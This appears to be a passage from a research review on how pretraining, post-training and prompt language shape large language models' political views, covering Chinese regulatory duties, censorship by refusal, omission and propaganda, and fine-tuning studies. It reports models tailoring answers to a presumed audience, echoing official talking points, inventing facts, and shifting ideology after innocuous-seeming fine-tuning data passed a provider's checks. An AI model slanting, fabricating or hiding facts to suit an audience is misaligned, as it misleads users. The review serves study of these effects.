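Lim and Röttger's study is the best protected against translation errors. Half of its issues came from Chinese articles and half from English ones, so a flaw in translating from one language to the other would affect only half of the issues. The prompts also came from everyday requests, in which a slightly stronger adjective matters less than in a statement that the model has to accept or reject.

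Missing answers are a more serious problem for the 14-language survey. According to the study's table, the smaller Llama model left an average of 29.3 of the 62 statements unanswered in Russian, against 0.5 in English, though the study's text gives the same figures as percentages. The test's scoring starts from a fixed value slightly on the right and authoritarian side. If an unanswered statement adds nothing to the score, a model that skips many statements in Russian will look less left-libertarian in Russian for that reason alone. But this can't explain all the differences, because the Qwen models answered almost everything in every language, and the social-axis scores of the two larger ones still differed between languages in 49 and 43 of the 91 pairs.

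Neutral answers can have a similar effect. In the German study, S1 answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. The prompt language may have changed only how often S1 took a side and left its positions much the same.

Refusals affect the results for a few issues in Lim and Röttger's study. On Chinese foreign surveillance, the models refused 19% of the Chinese-language prompts and 3% of the English ones, and nearly all the refusals came from Chinese models. The divergence measure treats a refusal as another kind of answer, so its value for this issue reflects both refusals and differences in opinion.

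The hardest problem to remove is that a prompt's language can imply a country. Someone who asks in Turkish whether taxes are too high is probably asking about Turkey, so a model with a single view of tax policy could reasonably give different answers in Turkish and English. Naming the country in the question solves this, and most of the research on China does so, but the model can still infer who is asking and adjust its answer to suit them.

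Models can make such an adjustment. When Salnikov and colleagues instructed them in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini's preference for the Chinese account over the American one rose from 19% to 95%, and GigaChat's rose from 14% to 100%. A prompt in Chinese might work like a much weaker version of that instruction. The same effect might explain why Mistral's chat model favoured France only when prompted in French in Bladon and Bent's tests.

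An effect of this kind would still change the answer the user gets, but it would mean that the model had learned to suit its answers to a supposed audience, not that text in one language had taught it a particular view. The model could learn to do this at either stage of training. Waight and colleagues found a link with press freedom, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since simple flattery wouldn't depend on how free the readers' press is.

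A more direct test would ask the same question in English from a user who mentions living in Beijing and in Chinese from a user who mentions living in Chicago. If the stated city changed the answers as much as the language did, the effect would mostly come from the model fitting its answers to the user. If the language still made most of the difference, the cause would more likely be the text the model learned from.

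## Chinese models under state rules and after retraining abroad

Chinese and American models differ most on subjects such as Tibet and the Uyghurs, which suggests that Chinese developers shaped those answers deliberately. Chinese law requires them to do so. It regulates both the text a developer trains on and the answers the finished chatbot gives, so developers may shape the answers at more than one stage of training.

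### Duties on data and duties on answers

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and covers services offered to the public in mainland China. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises its main duties. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must make sure their training data is lawful, and must prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before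 release. In 2024, 238 services completed this process.

A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), sets numerical requirements based on these principles. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped to draft. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including political ones such as subversion and harm to the national image, and others such as pornography and copyright infringement.

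| Requirement | Stage it affects |
|---|---|
| Reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Pretraining and post-training |
| Filter all training data, so that 96% of a hand-checked sample passes, and 98% of an automatically checked one | Pretraining and post-training |
| Combine foreign data with domestic data in reasonable proportions | Pretraining and post-training |
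| Have a reviewer approve every annotated safety example | Mainly post-training |
| Keep at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks | Finished model |
| Refuse at least 95% of the test questions that call for refusal, and at most 5% of those that don't | Finished model |

The questions that a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroes, so a company can't comply by having its chatbot avoid Chinese politics altogether. The chatbot has to answer many of these questions without harming the national image, which pushes it towards official positions. The test questions must also cover every language the service supports, so the duties apply to answers in English as well.

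The data rules are less strict. A sample passes even if 4% of it contains prohibited material, so a corpus of trillions of tokens can still include a great deal of such material. A companion standard, which covers training data in more detail, treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the main standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

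Chinese regulators have acted on training data. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, during which the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. Such blocking can happen in a filter outside the model, which is part of neither pretraining nor fine-tuning.

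### Refusals and missing facts

Studies of Chinese models often use "censorship" for three behaviours: refusing to answer, leaving out important facts, and endorsing an official view. These behaviours may well have different causes. A chatbot's apology for being unable to answer is uncommon in ordinary web text, so a model most likely learns it in post-training. Missing facts could come from a filtered pretraining corpus, and an official view could come from either stage.

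Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

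The researchers also counted answers that lacked the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Baichuan's figure understates its errors because the model refused so often. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely wrong.

Some of these answers disputed the question, some avoided its main point and some were made up. One Chinese model, when asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet according to law, and left out the Great Firewall. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That error seems more like ignorance than an official position, and could result from training text that didn't include his name. But the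 chatbots of 2023 invented facts about many people, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that thin training data can cause such errors without censorship.

Two comparisons suggest that companies intervene deliberately. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. That gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study based on a version from before the 2023 measures, refused least. Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain this, and that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

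An earlier test of Alibaba's Qwen 2, which Willison (2024) publicised, is weak evidence against the finding on language. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* reports over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, but the questions translated into Chinese were ones that Qwen had already refused in English. Selecting questions this way would make refusals fall in almost any other language.

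### Official positions

Counting only refusals can miss most of a model's censorship, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examines about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models didn't treat as harmful. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the other 97.3% with stock text favourable to China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". These percentages are shares of the censored prompts, not of all political questions.

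OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. A study that used this set without comparing Chinese models with American ones would have attributed refusals caused by ordinary safety training to Chinese censorship.

When R1 censored a prompt, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes before an answer. This looks like the result of training on prepared replies, since absorbing an opinion from web text would not obviously cause a model to skip its reasoning. R1 may still have learned the phrases in those replies during pretraining, because official wording is common on the Chinese web.

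The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls its score a measure of censorship, though it mostly measures endorsement. The score is the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

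In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 covers only capability and cost. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, since the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results. Its lack of neutrality matters less for the difference between languages, because CAISI tested the same model in the same way in each language.

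Newer models fit the idea that Chinese developers are moving from refusal to endorsement. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of open questions to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions. The national standard's limit on refusals would encourage this, though Ozerov didn't test whether it was the cause. But the models didn't always endorse official positions. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence.

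Ozerov also told models which country they were operating in. Models told they were working for a company in the United States generally gave answers less favourable to China. This fits the idea that models adjust their answers to a presumed audience, though Ozerov's summary doesn't separate the effect of the stated country from that of the prompt language.

The three behaviours can also appear in a single answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news, tested five Chinese models, according to The Decoder. When asked whether Taiwan's president held a Chinese identity card, the models avoided the question and repeated Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Across the whole test, only about a third of the Mandarin answers were accurate.

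*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics and found nearly the same refusals and official answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. Filters on public chatbots may explain some of the disagreement with CAISI and Ozerov. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, tested Kimi K2 Thinking both as a downloadable model and on Moonshot's international website. On Xinjiang, the downloadable model answered in line with the government's narrative. The website version began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal. That kind of refusal comes from the service, so it doesn't show what the model learned in pretraining or fine-tuning.

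### What little is known about base models

No published study appears to have measured all three behaviours in a Chinese base model. Naseh and colleagues write that censorship is part of R1's "base model", but they mean the downloadable version, which had already been post-trained.

The closest evidence on endorsement is that Qwen 2.5's base model scored neutral in Bladon and Bent's test, which didn't cover the subjects Chinese censors care about most.

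Willison reports that the Dolphin models, which other developers fine-tuned from Qwen 2, showed little or no Chinese censorship. If those developers started from Alibaba's base model, the refusals in Alibaba's chat version probably came from its post-training. If they started from the chat version, the result shows only that further training can remove refusals.

Omissions are harder to study because a model may know a fact and not mention it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* offers a possible tool, a classifier that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy. The study found signs of censorship in the output of every model it evaluated. Running the classifier on text from matching base and chat models would show whether the bias exists before post-training.

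### DeepSeek's training on American and Chinese models

Models whose training stages took place in different countries offer another way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained several Llama and Qwen models on answers from its R1 model, a method called distillation. The Llama versions combine American pretraining with Chinese post-training data, and the Qwen versions are Chinese at both stages.

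Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama version with Meta's Llama 3.3. They used an automated search that generates topics, prompts the model for help with each one, and records those the model refuses in at least half of attempts. To check the method, they ran it on Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, and found 31 of the 36 topics that Tulu's developers had trained it to refuse.

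The search found that DeepSeek's version of Llama censored criticism of the Communist Party. It also found that the model tended to skip its reasoning, as Naseh and colleagues saw R1 do. In a set of 300 answers, half of them refusals, the model skipped its reasoning before 96% of the refusals. It also did so before some brief, harmless answers and some long ones that followed the Party's position. Skipping the reasoning didn't itself cause many refusals. When the researchers made the model skip it on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

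This is good evidence that a model doesn't need Chinese pretraining to censor itself as Chinese models do. Meta had already done the pretraining, and training on DeepSeek's answers was enough to add the behaviour. But DeepSeek's pretraining may have had an indirect influence, because R1 wrote the answers, and its views could have come from its pretraining text as well as from its post-training.

Comparing the Qwen versions with the Llama versions would test whether Chinese pretraining has a further effect. If post-training determines a model's values, the two should give similar answers after the same training. If pretraining determines them, the Qwen versions should remain more favourable to official positions, perhaps especially in Chinese. If post-training adjusts existing values, both should shift by about the same amount, leaving the original gap between them.

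A simple count of censored answers could easily hide a difference between models that existed before fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama starts with log-odds of −1 for the official position and Qwen with 0, and that fine-tuning on DeepSeek's data adds 3 to both. They would end at +2 and +3, and would choose the official position 88% and 95% of the time. Both would look thoroughly pro-government, although their log-odds would still differ by 1.

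Naseh and colleagues tested all six distilled models for censorship, on both Llama and Qwen bases. Deciding between the views would also require scores for the models DeepSeek started from. The researchers used Llama 3 8B to help screen their prompts, so the choice of prompts partly ensured that an American starting model would refuse few of them. They did not use Qwen for screening. The starting models differ in other ways too. For example, Meta released Llama 3.3 only as a chat model, so DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version had already been through American post-training.

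### Perplexity's R1 1776

R1 1776 is a version of R1 that Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned to answer questions about China that the original had avoided. According to Rager and colleagues, Perplexity tested it on a fixed set of questions and found no remaining political censorship.

Rager and colleagues ran their own search on the 70-billion-parameter version. At full precision it resisted censorship, which supports Perplexity's claim. But they found refusals that followed the Party's position in a quantised copy, whose weights are rounded to 8-bit integers to save memory. If rounding alone was enough to bring the refusals back, Perplexity's training had probably suppressed them without fully removing them.

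The refusals that returned almost certainly came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning rather than Chinese pretraining, because the 70-billion-parameter version is a Llama model. Meta pretrained it, DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers, and Perplexity then retrained it. Later training can therefore cover up earlier post-training as well as pretraining, so a behaviour that returns when a chatbot's training is disturbed didn't necessarily come from its base model.

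The full-size R1 1776 is a better test case because DeepSeek did its pretraining. Testing it in Chinese would be especially useful, since Kimi's results show how much an English test can miss. But an official view that survived retraining could come from either DeepSeek's pretraining or its post-training. To separate the two, an American company would need to start from a Chinese base model and do all the post-training itself.

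### Other models built on Chinese ones

Developers abroad have produced many models that could be tested. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) puts the number of models derived from Qwen at more than 100,000. But the evidence on their politics still consists mostly of individual examples.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found official narratives in all of them. One of the models came from Abeja, a Japanese company that built on Qwen 2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it said it was inclined to support China's official position. When asked about the islands that both Japan and China claim, it acknowledged Japan's control if the question used only the Japanese name, but called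 them Chinese territory since ancient times if the question added the Chinese name.

One of the Abeja model's answers on Xinjiang also named Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer. Models usually learn to identify their developer in post-training, so at least some of what survived Abeja's retraining probably came from Alibaba's post-training, and the official views may have come from there too. The researchers asked each question only three times and were looking for examples of propaganda, so their tests can't show how common these answers are.

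They also describe versions of DeepSeek that kept official framing after developers had removed the refusals. Ozerov found something similar in fine-tuned Qwen models, some of which endorsed official positions less often than the original but still sometimes did so. A developer who checks only whether a retrained model answers questions about Tiananmen could therefore miss much of the official framing that remains.

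## How far fine-tuning can override earlier training

Retraining a Chinese model abroad seems to remove its refusals more easily than its official framing, but few of the developers set out to measure either. Experiments on left–right politics are better controlled. Researchers train a chat model further on text with a known slant and measure how far its answers move. The answers move easily, sometimes after a few hundred examples. It's harder to tell whether the new training overrides what the model learned in pretraining or in a company's post-training, because nearly all of these models had already been through both.

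*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), one of the earlier attempts, tuned models towards left- or right-wing views in English. Later studies have looked at how far such a change spreads to other languages and to subjects absent from the training data.

### English manifestos and five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested 15 chat models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used the same 239 voting-advice statements as Ceron and colleagues, and checked whether each model's answers stayed consistent under changes such as paraphrasing, negation or reordered options. Six models passed at least half of these checks: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5.

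The six models gave much the same answers in all five languages. Their overall left–right position in each of the other four languages did not differ significantly from their position in English. Answers differed slightly on single issues, most clearly on environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Answers varied far more between models than between languages. Surveys find that the average political position varies considerably between European countries, so the models weren't reproducing the opinions of each language's speakers.

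This similarity has two possible explanations. A model might have a single opinion on, say, corporate taxes, which it expresses in whatever language the user writes. Or it might have learned a separate opinion from the text in each language, and these might agree, perhaps because post-training pushed them all the same way. Both explanations predict the same answers, so Weeber and colleagues changed the models' opinions in English only. The answers in all five languages should move together if the model has one shared opinion, but only the English answers should move if the opinions are separate.

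The training data came from 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences in party manifestos originally written in English. Each sentence was used twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, for a total of 20,000 examples. For the left-wing model, the preferred answer was to agree with left-leaning sentences and disagree with right-leaning ones, and for the right-wing model it was the reverse. Agreement was the preferred answer in half of the examples, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything. The preferred and rejected answers in each pair also differed politically, which they usually don't in ordinary preference data.

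Weeber and colleagues trained left- and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO. On most issues, the answers moved in the intended direction by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages after training was in the right-wing Llama's answers on the welfare state. The shifts to the right were much larger than those to the left, which the researchers attribute to the models' initial left-wing leaning.

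The result is good evidence that political training in one Western language affects the model's answers in the others. It's weaker evidence about how the model stored its earlier opinions, because DPO may have taught a general habit of choosing the right-wing option. A model could apply that habit in German even if its original German opinions were separate from its English ones.

Weeber and colleagues' results also make it less likely that post-training done mostly in English created the gap between Chinese and English answers about China, because the effects of training in English carried over to other languages. But all five languages in their experiment use the Latin alphabet and share many tokens. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese articles, the effect was weaker in languages that shared fewer tokens with Chinese. The effects of training in English might therefore carry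 over to Chinese much less than to German.

The questionnaire results probably overstate how thoroughly the models changed, because the training examples used the same prompt templates as the test. Weeber and colleagues therefore also asked the models to write short opinionated statements on topics such as privatisation, renewable energy and police powers, and had Llama 3.1 70B judge the statements. The right-wing versions wrote less left-leaning text than the originals on nearly every issue, but most of what they wrote still leaned left, so a model can evidently learn to choose right-wing answers on a questionnaire while still making left-wing arguments. The researchers combined the scores for each model, so the results don't show whether the change in writing carried over to other languages.

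### Scripture in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, found a less uniform pattern. They took mT5, a multilingual model that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and trained it further on passages from the Bible, the Quran or Wikipedia in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, and separately on English news articles. They call this fine-tuning, but the model was trained to fill in missing text, as it had been in pretraining, so it was continued pretraining.

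The test had 237 questions from the World Values Survey, translated into 13 languages. Each offered two words to complete a sentence, such as whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work, and the word with the higher probability counted as the answer. Training on 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 35% of the answers when the text came from news and Wikipedia, and between 9% and 43% when it came from scripture.

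How much fine-tuning changed the model's answers depended more on the language of the question than on the language of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest model on all four languages together, 59% of its answers in Urdu changed, but only 22% in Vietnamese. The direction of the change also depended mostly on the language of the question. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers in Tagalog closer to survey results from all four countries the researchers compared, while its answers in Bengali mostly moved further away.

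Weeber and colleagues present their finding as a departure from that of Choenni and colleagues, and suggest that the results may differ because politics differs from culture, or Western languages from others. But both studies found that training in one language changes answers in others. In Choenni and colleagues' study, on average only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. The studies disagree on whether answers in different languages move in the same direction. The training text might be enough to explain that disagreement. Thousands of manifesto sentences marked right or wrong train a model to take a particular side, whereas a passage of scripture in Korean provides no clear signal about whether interesting work is important.

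Some of the changes in mT5's answers may not reflect values. The smallest version, which Choenni and colleagues used for most of their analysis, has only 300 million parameters, and its answers matched the real surveys poorly from the start. When two words have nearly equal probability, a tiny change reverses the model's answer. Articles from Reuters tended to change more answers than those from the left-leaning New Yorker or the right-leaning Fox News. When the researchers traced the same change across different training languages, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. They conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main cause of the changes.

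### From economics to crime and music

The effects of fine-tuning on one subject can also spread to others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude, a model from a different company, wrote three answers to each question: one from a free-market perspective, one that emphasised market failures and inequality, and one that was balanced. All the answers were dry and defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data.

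The researchers then asked about subjects the training hadn't covered. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average the original GPT-4.1 scored about 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint. These are the changes after fine-tuning:

| Subject | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
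| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of ten subjects | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Same average for Gemma 3 12B | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

Three other judge models gave very similar results, and answers about neutral subjects such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved. A smaller dataset, closer to what a company might use, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. It contained about 50 answers to workplace questions that emphasised diversity and inclusion.

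An answer about the tax base contains no opinion on prisons, so the link between them must come from earlier training. Pretraining is the more likely source, because people who favour free markets often hold conservative views on crime too, and a model that predicts their writing well will learn which opinions go together. On this account, fine-tuning selects a political outlook that the model learned in pretraining. Graham and colleagues also think the model infers an identity from the examples, but they haven't tested the mechanism.

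They compared fine-tuning with showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt, along with an instruction to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. On new economics questions, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. On other subjects, five left-leaning examples moved the answers by about +0.15 on average, roughly three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples had almost no effect (−0.01), and on crime they moved the answers slightly to the left.

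The paper says that examples in a prompt show which way fine-tuning will move a model. That holds for the left-leaning data but hardly for the right-leaning data. Graham and colleagues suggest that prompting can't override a model's safety training, which may be why fine-tuning was needed to move GPT-4.1 to the right. The comparison is also unequal, because the prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning made four passes over 200.

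Training in English also changed the model's answers in German. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice test, the original model agreed most with the Greens. After training on left-leaning economics, it agreed most with Die Linke, the left-wing party. After training on right-leaning economics, it still agreed most with the Greens, but its agreement with the free-market FDP rose from 49% to 63%. Training on a hundred short answers about music had a much larger effect. A model trained to prefer country music to hip-hop, among other conservative-sounding tastes, agreed with the far-right AfD on 89% of the test, up from 24%.

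These results may exaggerate the effect of ordinary post-training, because the model was trained only on slanted answers. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of everyday questions about coding and similar tasks, the average shift from the left-leaning economics answers fell to +0.10, and the shift from the right-leaning ones almost disappeared (−0.02). Political examples make up far less than half of real post-training data.

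### Why a neutral control matters

Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1's economic score on the Political Compass test to the right, from −8.4 to −3.5. The right-leaning answers moved it slightly less, to −4.0. The balanced answers also moved Gemma's average further right than the right-leaning answers did. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that balanced economics is right-wing relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. That is plausible, but dry factual answers on food safety also moved Gemma to the right by 0.03, almost as much as the right-leaning economics answers did (0.04). Gemma's shift after the right-leaning economics answers may therefore have had little to do with free markets.

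Fine-tuning on text without any political content can change a political score a great deal. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* fine-tuned four chat models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. For classification, the neutral dataset was film reviews and the political one was news articles with a known leaning. The study ran the test 2,693 times with different prompts and settings. Across the four models, four tasks and the test's two axes, neutral text changed the score significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons, and political text did so in 24 of 32.

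Training on neutral text caused some large shifts. Llama 3 8B's economic score moved by 3.2 points after training on mathematics problems, but by only 0.4 after training on political questions and answers. Still, the paper's claim that political and neutral data don't lead to different shifts is too strong. Gemma's social score moved by 2.0 points after training on the news articles, and by less than 0.4 in the opposite direction after training on the film reviews. Almost any text seems to cause a shift, but the content of the text can affect its size and direction.

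*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one model to favour coastal American teams and another to favour southern ones. Each was expected to adopt its region's politics, but both changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. For instance, both supported gun rights more than the original model did, yet they supported abortion. Their answers also became less coherent.

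One reason for such shifts may be that fine-tuning changes how a model responds to the order of the options in a test. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a test of 159 items, each a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the model's usual choice on 18% of the items before the right-leaning economics training and on 40% after it. In the first run, which always listed the right-leaning answer first, the share of left-leaning choices fell by 38 percentage points after the training. Averaging over both orders reduced the fall to 27 points, so about a third of the apparent political change came from a stronger preference for whichever answer was listed first.

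A neutral control gives a simple correction:

effect of the slant = shift after slanted data − shift after neutral data

With the balanced economics answers as the control, the right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 by −0.15 and the left-leaning ones moved it by +0.25. The corresponding figures for Gemma are +0.02 and +0.15, so its apparent shift to the right disappears. The balanced answers may have a political slant of their own, so answers of the same length and tone about an unrelated subject would be a better control.

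Studies that lack such a control can still be informative if they train on both left- and right-leaning data. Side effects of fine-tuning might push both models the same way, but they can't easily explain why one moves left and the other right. The manifesto experiment and the earlier one by Feng and colleagues, which used partisan news and Reddit posts, both pass this check. The size of each shift is less certain. If fine-tuning makes a left-leaning model answer more randomly, its score will drift towards the centre, which makes training to the right look stronger and training to the left look weaker. This could explain some of the difference Weeber and colleagues found between the two directions.

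### Which earlier training the new examples override

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence about pretraining is that most of them start from chat models. Llama 3.1, Phi-3.5 and GPT-4.1 had already gone through extensive post-training. If a few hundred examples can move such a model to the political right, they may be undoing that post-training and leaving the effects of pretraining intact.

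This objection has some support. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most base models were near the centre of American politics and the chat versions were close to strong Democrats, so a chat model that moves from the left to the centre may only have returned to its base model's position. But Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned left, so for a model like that, the same move would override something it learned in pretraining.

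Graham and colleagues compared the models' answers to American opinion polls with those of Democrats and Republicans, and subtracted the similarity to Republicans from the similarity to Democrats. GPT-4.1 scored +0.05 before fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and +0.01, or almost even, afterward. The fine-tuning may have removed the effect of OpenAI's post-training, or it may have covered a leaning from pretraining with an opposite one. Outsiders can't check which, because OpenAI hasn't released the base model.

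The model trained on conservative musical tastes ended at −0.06, closer to Republicans. If its base model was near the centre or left of it, as the base models in both of those studies were, this fine-tuning gave the model a new leaning rather than only undoing post-training. So fine-tuning can probably override the direction of any leaning from pretraining, at least on a forced-choice test.

Starting from a base model instead is difficult because it may not follow the required answer format, which is why Weeber and colleagues left base models out. Fine-tuning a base model on political questions teaches it the format and the politics at the same time, so a higher score afterwards could come from either. As a neutral control, researchers could train a second copy of the base model to answer questions about cookery or geography in the same format. The difference between the two copies would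 then show the effect of the politics.

### An experiment that would isolate pretraining

Even with that control, the experiment would show only how far fine-tuning can move one base model. To find out how much of a value from pretraining survives, a researcher has to vary the pretraining and keep everything else the same:

1. Pretrain two models from scratch on the same corpus, except that a small share of the text in one language takes opposite sides on an issue. That language should be one for which English post-training might not carry over, such as Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.
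2. Give both models identical post-training, once in English and once in the other language.
3. Measure their log-odds on the issue before and after, in both languages, using a format that base models can handle.
4. Train both models further on unrelated material, and measure again.

The important number is how much of the original gap between the two models remains:

share remaining = gap in log-odds after post-training ÷ gap before it

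Suppose the first model starts at +1 and the second at −1, a gap of 2. If post-training takes them to +4 and +2, the whole gap remains, as one would expect if post-training only adds an adjustment to what the base model had learned. If they end at +3.1 and +2.9, only a tenth remains, and post-training has overridden nearly all of the difference. A simple count of the models' choices would hardly distinguish the two cases. (All of these numbers are invented.)

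The fourth step trains both models further on cookery or computer code to test whether the change lasts. If the gap between them widens again, post-training had hidden the difference without removing it. If both models move by the same amount and the gap stays small, the movement is just a side effect of further training. This step would also be the first direct political test of the theory that models drift back towards their pretraining.

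Researchers have carried out several parts of this experiment:

| Study | Starting point | Language of the added text | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues | New models, pretrained from scratch | English | SFT in English |
| Waight and colleagues | Llama, with its original pretraining | Chinese | SFT, mostly in English |
| Choenni and colleagues | mT5, with pretraining only | Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Russian and English | None |
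| Weeber and colleagues | Chat models | English | None |

Graf and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of pretraining, because they planted their text in the pretraining corpus. But a preference for Airbus over Boeing has much less text supporting it than a political view that appears across millions of pages. They also worked only in English and didn't train the models again after SFT.

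Choenni and colleagues came closest to testing this across languages. Their model, mT5, had no post-training, so any change in its answers had to come from the new text's effect on what it had learned in pretraining. But that text wasn't designed to argue for particular political positions, and the study had no later training stage to show whether the changes lasted. In the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, SFT in Chinese weakened the effect of the Chinese articles more than SFT in English did. This is still the best available hint that the language of post-training affects how much earlier training it overrides.

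None of the four covers all the steps, but an experiment that did needn't be very expensive. Bilingual versions of the small models that Graf and colleagues pretrained would be enough for a first answer. Models that small handle questionnaires badly, so the test would have to compare the probabilities they assign to paired sentences that differ only in the side they take. Rounding the finished models' weights would take little compute and be a useful extra check, since rounding the smaller version of R1 1776 brought back refusals that its retraining had seemed to remove.
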